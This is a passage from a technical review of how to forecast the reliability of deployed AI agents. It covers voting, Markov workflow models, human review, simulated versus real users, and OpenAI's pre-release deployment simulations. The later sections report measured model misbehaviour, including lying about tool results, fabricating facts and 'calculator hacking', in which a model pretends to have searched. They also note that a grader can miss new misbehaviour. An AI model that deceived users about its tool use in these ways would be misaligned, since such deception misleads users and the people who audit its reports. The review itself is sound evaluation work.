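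The vote would have failed on about 8% of demands if all of Gemini's failures had coincided with Qwen's, and on close to none if they had never coincided. If the failures were independent, the rate would be in between, with both models failing in about three runs. No such runs occurred, but all of Gemini's failures came from one substance and all of Qwen's from three others. With seven substances, there was a 4 in 7 chance of no overlap even if the substances hard for one model were unrelated to those hard for the other.

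*Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) uses a more flexible model. Each case has some probability of putting all the voters into a shared state with a different error rate, and the voters err independently within each state. Suppose 10% of tickets are hard, and each voter is wrong on 60% of the hard tickets and 5% of the rest. Each voter's average error rate is 10.5%. A majority of three is wrong on 7.1% of tickets, while assuming independence at the average rate would give 3.1%.

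### Agreement on the same runs

The predicted and fitted ranges for the vote overlap in both analyses, which Tunctürk and colleagues describe as a consistency check. This is weaker evidence than a successful forecast, because both ranges come from the same calls on the same nine substances. If those substances were unusually easy, both failure rates would be too low, and they would still agree. The comparison tests only whether the equation turns the models' separate failures into roughly the right number of failed votes.

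Even on that narrower question, the evidence is mixed. The equation predicts that about three votes would fail because two models were wrong, but none failed that way. The one vote that failed did so for a reason the equation leaves out. A server error lost Gemini's call on acetone, so the two remaining models had to agree on every statement, and one of them missed one. A real forecast would require fixing the predicted range before running the vote on new substances. Testing more substances would probably also have led to more lost calls.

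### A Markov model of purchasing

Multiplying the steps' success rates isn't enough when a workflow can return to an earlier step. A Markov model handles this by giving each state probabilities for what happens next. Suppose the agent completes a refund correctly 70% of the time, makes a mistake 10% of the time, and asks the customer for more details and starts again the other 20%. If $v$ is the chance of eventual success, then $v = 0.7 + 0.2v$, so $v$ is 87.5%. As with retries, this estimate is too optimistic if the tickets that come back are mostly hard ones.

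In *The Stochastic Gap*, Pal and Bhattacharya (2026) fitted a Markov model to a multinational company's purchasing records, which cover 251,734 cases and about 1.6 million events. Each state combines the latest activity (such as recording an invoice), the type of item, whether the invoice must be checked against a goods receipt, the size of the purchase, and whether a person or a system acted. For each state, the model records how often each activity came next.

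More detailed states make it more plausible that the next step depends only on the current state, but they leave less data for each estimate. Adding all the other details to the latest activity raised the number of states from 42 to 668. The share of steps that followed a pattern with fewer than 1,000 examples rose from 3.2% to 12.5%. A company with a few hundred logged tickets would have to use much less detailed states.

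The study's "agent" is a rule that chooses the most common next activity. It passes the decision to a person if the state has fewer than 50 past examples, the purchases involved are too valuable, or the next step is too uncertain. The measure of uncertainty is entropy, which is zero bits when the same activity always follows and two bits when four activities are equally likely.

Pal and Bhattacharya set the probabilities from the first 80% of cases and tested the rule on the last 20%. If $m_t$ is the share of past cases in which the chosen activity came next at step $t$, and $G_t$ is 1 when the rule passes the step to a person and 0 otherwise, the predicted chance that a case goes well is the average over cases of

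$$\prod_t \left[G_t + (1-G_t)\,m_t\right].$$

These are the results for three limits on entropy:

| Limit | Correct steps, predicted | Correct steps, actual | Good cases, predicted | Good cases, actual | Steps passed to people, per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 bits | 72.1% | 68.4% | 52.0% | 55.6% | 3.02 |
| 2.0 bits | 67.5% | 63.7% | 40.4% | 49.6% | 2.26 |
| 2.25 bits | 65.4% | 61.5% | 35.4% | 45.2% | 1.90 |

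The predictions are too high for single steps and too low for whole cases. Pal and Bhattacharya attribute the low whole-case predictions to positive dependence between steps, meaning that a case that has followed the usual route so far is likely to keep following it. The ten-step example at the start of this section has the same pattern. The effect of dependence is probably larger than the table suggests, because accurate single-step success rates would have made the whole-case predictions even lower.

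This is a better test than refitting the same runs because it uses later cases. But the formula uses the states that each later case went through, so the test apparently treats the mix of work as known. A company forecasting next month's tickets would have to predict that mix as well.

Small changes to the limit can greatly change how many cases need a person. In the full log, raising it from 1.5 to 2.0 bits increased the share of steps that the rule could handle alone from 53% to 72%, and the share of whole cases from 7% to 50%. The effect is large because a few common states, such as the one after creating a purchase order, appear in most cases, and the limit determines whether those states are automated.

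### Matching the record

This test did not use a language model. A step counts as correct if the rule chose the activity that came next in the records. The next step starts from the recorded state even if the rule chose wrongly, so the test never shows what happens after a mistake.

Scoring by agreement with the record can also understate success. If an employee recorded the goods before the invoice, the rule gets no credit for choosing the opposite order, even if that order would have been equally acceptable. A customer-service agent would likewise get no credit for sensibly asking for an order number that the employee had looked up.

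Other cases would get credit they don't deserve, because an agent could match "record invoice" but enter the wrong amount, or copy an employee's mistake. The purchasing log includes cancelled invoices and changed prices, at least some of which probably corrected earlier errors.

The figures for good cases also count every step passed to a person as correct, so a rule that passed every step to a person would score 100%. At the strictest limit in the table, people handled about three steps per case. If they got each step right 90% of the time, the success rate would fall from 56% to roughly 40%. With no human help and the limit at 2.0 bits, the rule completed only 16.1% of cases with every step matching the record.

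### Reviewers who also make mistakes

In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) include the reviewers' success rate in the calculation. Their framework, READY, looks for the least human review that meets a reliability target. They tested it on 750 audits of patient records, with questions such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury after a CT scan. Each of 16 AI systems gave a verdict and stated its confidence. The workflow accepts verdicts above a confidence threshold and sends the rest to a clinician.

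If the workflow accepts a share $c$ of cases, a share $a$ of those are right, and reviewers succeed on a share $h$ of the others, the overall reliability is

$$R = ca + (1-c)h.$$

This is a weighted average, so it can't exceed the larger of $a$ and $h$. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that $h$ was 90%. None of the 16 systems was right on 90% or more of its accepted cases at any threshold, so a workflow could reach at most 90%, and only by sending every case to a person. One system, Gemini 3.1 Pro, met the 76% target that way, so its result contains no information about the AI system.

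For Claude Sonnet 5, the workflow sent 29.6% of cases to reviewers and had an estimated reliability of 85.6%. Nearly a third of those successes, or 26.6 points, come from the assumed 90%. The study never ran the review step. It repeated the analysis with other assumptions, with these averages over all systems and a range of targets:

| Assumed reviewer success | Average share of cases reviewed | Highest target met without reviewing everything |
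|---|---|---|
| 80% | 76% | 77.5% |
| 85% | 65% | 80.5% |
| 90% | 53% | at least 85% |
| 100% | 39% | at least 85% |

A single value of $h$ also ignores that the workflow selects which cases reviewers see. Based on the published breakdown of results, Sonnet 5 was right on about 84% of the cases the workflow accepted and 55% of those it sent to reviewers. If the cases sent to reviewers were also harder for clinicians, and clinicians got only 75% of them right, the overall reliability would be about 81%. Seeing a wrong verdict may also influence reviewers. Chatrath and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone.

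They address this problem most usefully by reporting the lowest reviewer success rate at which the workflow would still meet its target. For Sonnet 5 it is 68%, well below the assumed rate. For GPT-5.6-Luna it is 89%, so reviewers only slightly worse than assumed would make the workflow miss the target. A company can check whether its reviewers reach the required rate by having a second person audit some of the reviewed cases.

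The study did test the AI part on new cases. It chose each threshold on 375 cases and applied it to the other 375. A threshold passed if the lower confidence limit for reliability on the second half reached the target. When the researchers chose thresholds that just met the target on the first half, only 46% passed. With a safety margin of five percentage points, 95% did. A company that picks a threshold from its benchmark log should expect similar failures on new cases unless it leaves a margin.

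In the running example, suppose one ticket in ten is an exception and all exceptions go to people, who handle 90% of them correctly. The forecast rises from 870 to about 930 successes in a thousand tickets. If people succeed on only 70% of exceptions, it rises to 910. If people also took the routine tickets and handled 90% of those correctly, the total would be 900, because the agent succeeds on more than 90% of routine tickets. Sending only the exceptions to people requires the company to recognize them before the agent starts work.

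### Dependence in chains and votes

Assuming that successes are independent can make a forecast too low for a chain of steps and too high for a majority vote. In the example from the start of this section, half of the bills succeed at every step and the other half have an 80% chance at each step. Ten steps in a row succeed 55% of the time, but assuming independence gives 35%. If three agents instead vote on a single step, and wrong agents agree with each other, the majority is right 94.8% of the time, but assuming independence gives 97.2%. The failures all fall on the harder half of the bills, so more bills get through all ten steps, but two agents are also more likely to fail on the same bill and outvote the third.

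The four studies treat dependence differently, and their checks could detect different errors:

| Study | Assumption about dependence | Check on the result |
|---|---|---|
| Meyerson and colleagues | Answers to the same move fail independently, after removing suspicious ones | One complete run |
| Tunctürk and colleagues | Models fail independently, apart from an optional cause shared by all three | Votes from the same runs |
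| Pal and Bhattacharya | Steps are independent once the states are known | Later cases, with a simple rule as the agent |
| Chatrath and colleagues | Reviewers succeed equally often on every case | New cases for the AI systems, none for the reviewers |

A simulation can draw a difficulty for each ticket and use it throughout the workflow, rather than choosing one of these assumptions for each part. A hard ticket would then lower the agent's chance of success at every step, make several voters more likely to fail together, and be harder for the reviewer. To estimate how strongly the parts are linked, the company needs results for different parts of the workflow on the same tickets, which separate tests of each part can't provide.

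It could start by sending 50 test bills through the complete workflow and comparing the success rate with the product of the separately measured rates. The standard error would be about 7 percentage points, small enough to tell 35% from 55%. Detecting the vote's 2.4-point error just as reliably would take about 700 bills.

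## Comparing simulated users and environments with real ones

In most customer-service benchmarks, a language model plays the customer and a test database stands in for the company's systems. The earlier forecast of 870 tickets allowed five percentage points for the difference between simulated and real conditions, but that figure was a guess. Running the same agent on the same tasks under both conditions measures the difference.

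### People in place of simulated customers

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, asked roughly 340 people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play the customer in retail tasks from τ-bench. The agent was always GPT-4o, a 2024 model. They first ran the agent five times on each task, with GPT-4o also playing the customer, and then chose three tasks for each possible number of successes, from zero to five. Each participant attempted four of these 18 tasks.

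The agent succeeded 45.2% of the time with American participants and 50.0% of the time with simulated customers, but the gap was much larger on some groups of tasks. On tasks it had failed in all five simulated runs, it succeeded with people 30.8% of the time. On tasks it had completed in three of five simulated runs, it succeeded with people only 39.0% of the time. Excluding that first group, the published figures imply success rates of 48% with people and 60% with simulated customers.

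To measure the gap level by level, Seshadri and colleagues adapted the expected calibration error (ECE):

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_i w_i\,|h_i - s_i|.$$

Here $h_i$ is the success rate with people at difficulty level $i$, $s_i$ is the rate with simulated customers, and $w_i$ is the share of human conversations at that level. The ECE for American participants was 15.1 points, about three times the difference between the averages, because gaps in opposite directions cancel in an average but not in the ECE. Forecasting requires the signed gaps, $h_i - s_i$, because a company whose tickets are mostly of medium difficulty has few very hard ones to offset the overestimate at that level.

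Part of the 30.8-point gap probably comes from how the researchers chose the tasks. They apparently used the same five runs to set each task's difficulty level and to measure its simulated success rate. An agent that sometimes succeeds at a task can still fail it five times in a row, so some of the "0%" tasks probably had a true success rate above zero. Fresh simulated runs of the chosen tasks would have removed this bias.

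An agent's success rate also depends on which model plays the customer. On all 115 retail tasks, the same agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer to 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested a GPT-5.2 agent on all 165 retail and airline tasks with 451 people and 31 simulated customers. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It succeeded more often, up to 77.8% of the time, with most of the general-purpose models that played customers. These models tended to volunteer more information at the start than people did and complain less when something went wrong.

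The study also measured how much people differ from each other, because three separate groups of people attempted the tasks. The ECE between these groups was 8.1 points, which chance could easily produce with one conversation per task. The ECE was 9.6 points with GPT-4o as the customer and 17.2 with GPT-5.1. An ECE of 10 points is therefore weak evidence that a simulated customer is unrealistic.

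Making the simulated customer sound more human doesn't necessarily help. In a test on 50 tasks, Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini, which played the customer, to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration. It became less polite, as intended, but the ECE rose from 18 to 29 points.

Neither study used customers with real problems. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated customers. They blamed the user alone for 28 of the failures with people and 18 of those with simulated customers. Some participants presumably misread their instructions, which real customers don't have. Zhou and colleagues discarded conversations that a language model judged to be poor role-playing, which may have removed some realistic confusion as well.

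### Real customers and recorded sessions

The closest comparison with real customers comes from the bank Nubank's operations in Brazil. In *Screen Before You Serve*, Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues (2026) took four deployed versions of a card-delivery agent and had a language model grade 1,000 real and 250 simulated conversations for each. The simulated scores ranked the best and worst versions correctly but swapped the middle two. The correlation between simulated and real scores was 0.74. With only four versions, a correlation at least this strong, positive or negative, would occur about a quarter of the time if the scores were unrelated.

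For the worst version, the failure score was 0.556 in simulation and 0.437 with real customers, so the simulation was too pessimistic, the opposite of the usual result on τ-bench. The customer wrote 50 words or fewer in 89% of real conversations and 22% of simulated ones. Since the simulated customers didn't make the same requests as the real ones, the gap could come from the requests as well as from the customers' behaviour. Alcobaça and colleagues, who work at Nubank and at the company that sells the simulator, use it to decide which versions to test live and don't expect it to reproduce production figures.

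Studies of coding agents have mostly tested whether simulated users resemble real ones. In *SWE-Together* (2026), annotators who saw a simulated and a real user side by side picked the simulated one as real in 46% of 312 judgments, close to chance. This doesn't establish that an agent would succeed equally often with both. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) built simulated users from 89 recorded sessions, and these users' replies were closer to the real ones than those of three other simulators. But in 52% of the replays examined, the simulated user asked for work that the real user never requested.

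### Four meanings of success in a smart home

A simulated tool can mislead in the same way as a simulated customer. Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SimVerity*, sent the same commands to a smart-home simulator and to lights in a real home, where a camera recorded what happened. The simulator passed all 240 tests. The number of real failures depended on the question:

| Question | Failures in 240 tests |
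|---|---|
| Completion: had the change registered when the command finished? | 240 |
| Reported state: did the software show the change at the chosen time? | 20 |
| Observable effect: did the camera see the change at that time? | 42 |
| Settled effect: was the light right in the end? | 0 |

The lights always ended up in the right state, but some took a fraction of a second longer than the simulator assumed. A single success score would have been anywhere from 0% to 100%, depending on how success was defined. Refunds could have the same problem over a longer period if the payment system accepts the request at once but the customer's account shows it an hour later. An agent that checks too soon might issue a second refund. The company should therefore decide what counts as success, and when to check, before comparing simulated and real results.

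Zhan and colleagues also tried to predict which passes would fail in the real home. Their risk profile uses Jeffreys's rule to estimate a failure rate for each combination of question, action and chain of devices. They froze the estimates and tested them on a new chain, in which a door sensor controls a lamp. The passes in this test came from the home's real software running with virtual devices, not from the simulator.

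The table gives Brier scores, the average squared difference between the predicted probability of failure and the outcome (1 for a failure, 0 otherwise). Lower scores are better.

| Prediction | 3 sessions, 36 tests | 8 later sessions, 96 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1% risk for every pass | 0.191 | 0.317 |
| Failure rate by device chain and time of check | 0.162 | 0.200 |
| Lookup of measured delays by action and device | 0.164 | 0.034 |
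| SimVerity's risk profile | 0.111 | 0.088 |

Trusting every pass was the worst choice in both groups of sessions. The risk profile beat the rates by device chain in all 11 sessions, but the simple lookup beat the profile in seven of the eight later ones. Zhan and colleagues suggest that the lookup does well when conditions are stable. They ran the later sessions in one day and used curtains to control the light. Six of the eight had identical results on all 12 tests, so together they provide much less evidence than eight independent sessions would. The evidence that the profile does better in changing conditions is also weak, because it comes from three sessions and the profile's lead over the lookup in them could have been chance. A company with stable tools could reasonably start with a table of measured delays for each tool.

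Adding another simulator didn't help. It gave the same result as the original on every case that both could evaluate, and it missed the same kinds of failure.

### Turning a gap into a correction

Suppose a company simulates $N$ tasks and also runs a random sample of $n$ tasks under both simulated and real conditions. Let $f$ be the simulated outcome of a task and $Y$ the real one, with 1 for success and 0 for failure. A method called prediction-powered inference adds the average difference in the paired sample to the simulated average. *PERRY* (2025) gives the formula as

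$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i - f_i).$$

If the two samples are independent, its variance is $\operatorname{Var}(f)/N + \operatorname{Var}(Y-f)/n$. With few pairs, the second term dominates.

Hickok (2026), in *SO-101 Bench*, provides real paired data from a robot arm. An agent based on GPT-6.1 Sol attempted the same 45 arrangements of household objects in simulation and on the physical arm. It succeeded on 38 in simulation and 29 in reality, and the outcomes agreed on 34. These totals imply the following results:

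| | Real success | Real failure |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated success | 28 | 10 |
| Simulated failure | 1 | 6 |

The difference $Y - f$ is −1 for ten arrangements, +1 for one and zero for the rest. It averages −0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.457, so the correction is −20 points with a standard error of $0.457/\sqrt{45}$, or 6.8 points. The agent scored 83.2% on the full benchmark of 916 simulated tasks, so the corrected estimate for the physical arm is 63.2%, with a 95% interval from about 49% to 77%.

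The 45 real trials alone give 64.4% with a standard error of 7.2 points, so adding 916 simulated tasks barely improved the precision. The improvement was small because a task's simulated outcome was only moderately correlated with its real outcome (0.45). The correction is more precise than real trials alone only if $Y - f$ varies less than $Y$. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) applied the same method to robots, and *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) reports that the extra simulated runs brought no gain when the correlation was low.

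The method also requires choosing pairs at random, but Hickok could use only objects he still owned, so the 45 arrangements may not represent the other tasks. He also scored the real trials by hand, while software scored the simulated ones, and this difference in scoring could account for some of the 20 points.

The two-loop simulation can include a correction by drawing a new value on each pass of the outer loop (here from a distribution with mean −0.20 and standard deviation 0.068) and adding it to the success rate, keeping the result between 0 and 1. A single average correction is valid only for the mix of tasks in the paired sample. If the company has enough pairs, it should estimate separate corrections for routine tickets and exceptions, because the τ-bench results show that the gap can change sign with difficulty.

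### New agents, customers and tools

Hickok ran four other robot controllers on the same arrangements. The simulation ranked all five systems correctly, but it overstated their success rates by 9, 13, 20, 31 and 31 points. These gaps have a standard deviation of about 10 points. Chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 7.5 points in samples of 45, and subtracting the variances leaves a real spread of about 7 points between systems. For a sixth system, the best correction would be to subtract 21 points from the simulated success rate, with a standard error of about 8 points, which is itself a rough estimate from five systems.

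A correction calculated for one simulator is weak evidence of the correction another needs. In *RobotAgentBench* (2026), a coding agent using GPT-6 Astra scored 34.2 in simulation and 31.9 on a real robot.

Conversations add another difficulty because a simulated customer reacts to the agent's style. In *Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows*, Teja, Talur and colleagues (2026) gave a simulated user 500 sets of instructions for making bookings. It followed them correctly in 62.8% of cases when the assistant said only which task had succeeded or failed, and in 92.8% when the assistant also repeated the details of each attempt. An update that makes the company's agent repeat details could therefore raise its simulated success rate much more than its real one, and a correction estimated before the update would be too small.

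The right correction also depends on who the customers are. In the study by Seshadri and colleagues, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The rate with simulated users was 50.0%, so the corrections would be +0.6 and −10.6 points. Using the first group's correction for the second would overstate the number of successes by 112 per thousand tickets. The differences between countries were smaller and not statistically significant.

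The gap may disappear with a new tool. Zhan and colleagues repeated their tests at two other sites and found no failures of completion or reported state. The software there updated a device's status only after the device confirmed the change, so a correction based on the original home would have been wrong.

Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly in simulation and then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks that covers each domain and includes easy and hard cases. The company could do this whenever it changes its agent, customers or tools. If the outcomes varied as much as in Hickok's data, 20 new pairs would give a standard error of about 10 points, which is small enough to detect a 30-point change in the gap but not a 10-point change.

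## Forecasts checked against deployed systems

The tests with paid participants, smart lights and the robot arm measured the gap between simulated and real conditions after both sets of results were in, whereas a forecast has to be fixed before anyone sees the real results. The most thorough published attempt to forecast the behavior of a deployed AI system comes from OpenAI. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, June 2026) reports forecasts of how often new models would misbehave in ChatGPT and compares them with what the models did.

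The deployment simulation method forecasts rates of misbehaviour, such as lying about the result of a tool call, rather than task success. It starts from real conversations instead of a benchmark, so the mix of requests comes from the traffic. The results therefore can't show whether a simulation built on benchmark success rates would work. But some of the method's errors have causes that would also affect a ticket simulation.

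### Replaying conversations with a new model

The method has five steps:

1. Sample user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, in an environment that imitates the real one.
3. Search the replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
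4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix a grading prompt for each kind, and count how often each occurs. These rates are the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same grading prompts to the new model's real conversations and compare the rates.

Because the prompts stay fixed, a grader that is slightly too strict affects both the forecast and the outcome, so the two rates can agree even if both are wrong. The grader here was another OpenAI model, GPT-5 Thinking.

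The simulation covers only one reply per conversation. Williams and colleagues tried simulating more turns and found no meaningful improvement. One reply may be enough to forecast misbehaviour that appears in a single reply, but whether a refund succeeds usually depends on the whole conversation. To forecast refunds, the company would need to simulate the customers too.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, around 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. It left out business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, so the forecasts apply only to the remaining traffic. They cover 20 kinds of misbehaviour.

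The forecasts for GPT-5.4 are the best evidence because the researchers fixed them before inspecting the production measurements. They registered a first set on March 6, 2026, before the release. After improving the simulation, they registered a second set on April 20, the day before they first looked at the outcomes. The second set came after the release, but it couldn't have been fitted to the results. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were entirely retrospective.

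### Large changes

The simulation was good at predicting whether a misbehaviour would become more or less common. Over three releases, there were 13 cases in which the real rate of a kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them. OpenAI's usual test, a set of difficult prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave, predicted 7 correctly.

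Three of the difficult prompts' six misses concern extremist content. The prompts produced no failures of that kind with any model, so they predicted no direction. Without those three cases, the simulation's lead is much smaller, with 9 of 10 correct against 7 of 10 for the prompts. Only four of the 13 cases come from GPT-5.4, and the simulation predicted all four correctly.

Forecasting the rates themselves was harder. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies:

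| Misbehaviour | Previous model, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for lying about tools is impressive because the rate tripled and the simulation still came within 5% of it. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted a sharp fall from the previous model's rate, but the real rate more than tripled.

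### Beating the assumption of no change

The simplest competing forecast is that every rate will stay where it was with the previous model. Williams and colleagues had predicted that the simulation would beat this forecast. The simulation was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse, and the study found no evidence that it was better overall (p = 0.66).

The simulation was more accurate than a no-change forecast in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. This is less encouraging than it looks, because a no-change forecast is by definition off by at least a factor of 1.5 in the first group and by less in the second. Grouping the categories this way was bound to help the simulation in the first group and hurt it in the second, and nobody knows before release which categories will change that much. Even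 if the two forecasts were equally likely to be more accurate in each category, the simulation would win at least 8 of 11 about 11% of the time.

The scoring rule matters too. The study scored each forecast by the negative log-likelihood of the real counts. For a rare event with actual rate $q$ and forecast $p$, the extra loss from the forecast's error is approximately

$$q\ln\frac{q}{p} - q + p.$$

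Errors on common misbehaviours add more to the loss. With rates per 100,000 replies, the loss is 105 for fabricated facts, where the forecast was too low by a factor of 2.5, and 73 for calculator hacking, where it was too low by a factor of 21. Compared with assuming no change, the simulation did about 157 points worse on these two categories and 97 points better on lying about tools. The differences on the other 17 categories nearly cancel out, so the overall result depends mostly on these three.

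Some of the headline figures have a similar problem, because some misbehaviours are always a hundred times more common than others and any sensible forecast would reproduce that difference. The forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across 60 combinations of category and release. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the research, gives a median error of a factor of 1.5. When calculated from the published GPT-5.4 rates, the correlation is 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast of no change, and the median error is a factor of about 1.5 for both.

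The simulation did somewhat better against rate forecasts based on the difficult prompts, winning 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues don't count this as confirmation, because they corrected an error in the competing forecasts after seeing the outcomes. The forecasts registered in March, before release, didn't significantly beat either competitor (p = 0.64 against no change and 0.13 against the difficult prompts).

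A company replacing its agent should make the same comparison. If the old agent succeeded on 85% of live tickets, the company can forecast 85% for the new one without a simulation, so a simulation is worth running only if its forecast is more accurate. A first deployment has no previous rate to use as a forecast, so even a rough simulation is more likely to be useful.

### Errors from the environment and from the traffic

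A replay can go wrong because the imitation environment differs from the real one, or because users send the new model different requests. Williams and colleagues separated these errors by also replaying GPT-5.4 on its own conversations. Let $r(5.4\to5.2)$ be the rate when GPT-5.4 answers conversations from GPT-5.2's deployment, $r(5.4\to5.4)$ the rate when it answers its own, and $r(5.4)$ the real rate. Then

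$$\frac{r(5.4\to5.2)}{r(5.4)} = \underbrace{\frac{r(5.4\to5.2)}{r(5.4\to5.4)}}_{\text{traffic}} \times \underbrace{\frac{r(5.4\to5.4)}{r(5.4)}}_{\text{environment}}.$$

The traffic factor compares the same model in the same environment on different conversations. The environment factor compares simulated and real replies to the same kind of traffic. The two can partly cancel if one is above 1 and the other is below 1.

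The environment caused most of the error in the forecasts that were furthest off. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The forecast for calculator hacking was off by a factor of 21, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight. Chance can't explain the gap, because the forecast rate of 1.7 per 100,000 is about three cases in 200,000 conversations, and the real rate would have produced about 70.

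Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was generating the replies with different software from the live service, which they have since fixed. Tools are a more lasting problem. A browser returns whatever is on the web that day, and a replay weeks later may get something else, so it makes sense that the misbehaviour the simulation missed most badly involved the browser.

The traffic factor was probably small because people used GPT-5.4 for much the same things as GPT-5.2. That could easily change if a new model came with a new tool. For the typical category, rates also varied more from week to week within one deployment than from one deployment to the next, though changes to the models' instructions may explain some of this. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling only the most recent conversations.

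The company can measure its environment error before it releases anything, because it needs only the agent already live. Suppose that agent succeeded on 85% of last month's tickets, but on only 78% of the same tickets when the company replayed them in its test system with simulated customers. The seven-point gap comes from the test system, the simulated customers or the grading, since the agent and the tickets are the same. The company can see traffic error only after the release.

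Comparing two simulated rates also removes some of the environment error. The simulated rate of harassment fell 3%, from 37.6 for GPT-5.2 to 36.5 for GPT-5.4. Applying that fall to GPT-5.2's real rate of 56.0 gives a forecast of 54 for GPT-5.4, much closer to its real rate of 63.4 than the raw forecast of 36.5. The same adjustment would have clearly improved the forecast for four of the nine kinds of content with published figures and clearly worsened it for two. The average gain is modest, and the adjustment wouldn't help where the environment affects the two models differently.

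### Forecasts that nobody could check

OpenAI has used the method for later releases but has had less success checking the results. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report for the model released after GPT-5.4, gave forecasts for GPT-5.5 and warned that some had significant biases. Three months later, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) stated that a fair check of those forecasts was infeasible because the simulation software had changed too much.

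The harassment figures suggest how large the change was. In April, OpenAI forecast 56 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.5. In July, it forecast 8.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol and found no significant difference from GPT-5.5. So the estimate for GPT-5.5 must have fallen several-fold, presumably because OpenAI changed how it measured harassment. A company that improves its grader after making a forecast should keep the old version to score that forecast.

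The July report also gives a median error of 1.2 for the new software. This figure comes from replaying GPT-5.5 on its own conversations, so it covers error from the environment but not from the traffic. The environment caused the largest errors, so this is a real improvement, although the median barely reflects rare large errors like calculator hacking. The report predicts 40% more disallowed sexual content with GPT-5.6 Sol and about 40% fewer bad replies about mental health. It flags changes at a significance level of 0.1 without correcting for the number of categories. If it tested the same 11 kinds of content as the GPT-5.4 study, about one false alarm per release would be normal.

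### Misbehaviour that nobody had listed

Step 3 looks for new kinds of misbehaviour. Williams and colleagues know of only one in these releases, calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1. They ran their automatic search after that release, but it would have found calculator hacking if they had run it before. Finding one fairly common misbehaviour is weak evidence that the search would find others.

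The forecast for GPT-5.4 was that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in more than about 0.003% of replies, and the search of real conversations found none. This conclusion assumes that the search detects any behaviour that appears at least ten times in 700,000 conversations. A new kind of misbehaviour that the grading model doesn't classify as misaligned would go undetected in both the simulation and real use.

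OpenAI also doesn't expect the method to measure events that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A service that receives a thousand tickets a week would take almost four years to receive 200,000, but it would also have far fewer old tickets to replay. If it replayed 5,000 and a type of error never appeared, that error could still affect up to three in every 5,000 tickets.

### Replaying coding agents

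An agent that changes files and calls outside services is much harder to replay than a chat. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model simulate the tools' responses. They tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI staff had used Codex, the company's coding agent.

The simulated tools were unconvincing at first. A model that saw a real and a simulated session side by side mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the tool simulator several kinds of extra information:

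- the original session, so that an identical tool call could get an identical answer, including any temporary faults
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could run harmless commands
- a database of past tool calls and their responses
- read-only access to network services

With all of these, the simulated session passed as real 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions in this environment, the rates of misbehaviour were also about the same as in real use. The second result is more useful for forecasting, because a simulated session can look real and still lead to a different number of failures.

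The tests used only sessions for which OpenAI had the complete code, and few companies could reconstruct old sessions so closely. The original session also becomes less helpful when the new agent takes a different route. If the old customer-service agent looked up an order and the new one goes straight to the refund system, the simulator has to make up a plausible answer, which may not match the customer's actual balance. Williams and colleagues made forecasts for GPT-5.5 in this setting but didn't report how the forecasts compared with its later use by staff.

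OpenAI has continued to use this kind of simulation to compare models. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. As with simulated customers, comparing two models requires less accuracy than forecasting either model's rate.

### Public conversations as a substitute

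Outside researchers can't replay ChatGPT's private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users agreed to share their conversations in return for free access to older OpenAI models. Williams and colleagues had newer models answer 100,000 of these conversations. The resulting forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private conversations. When two models were compared, the WildChat forecasts were right about which was better 63.9% of the time.

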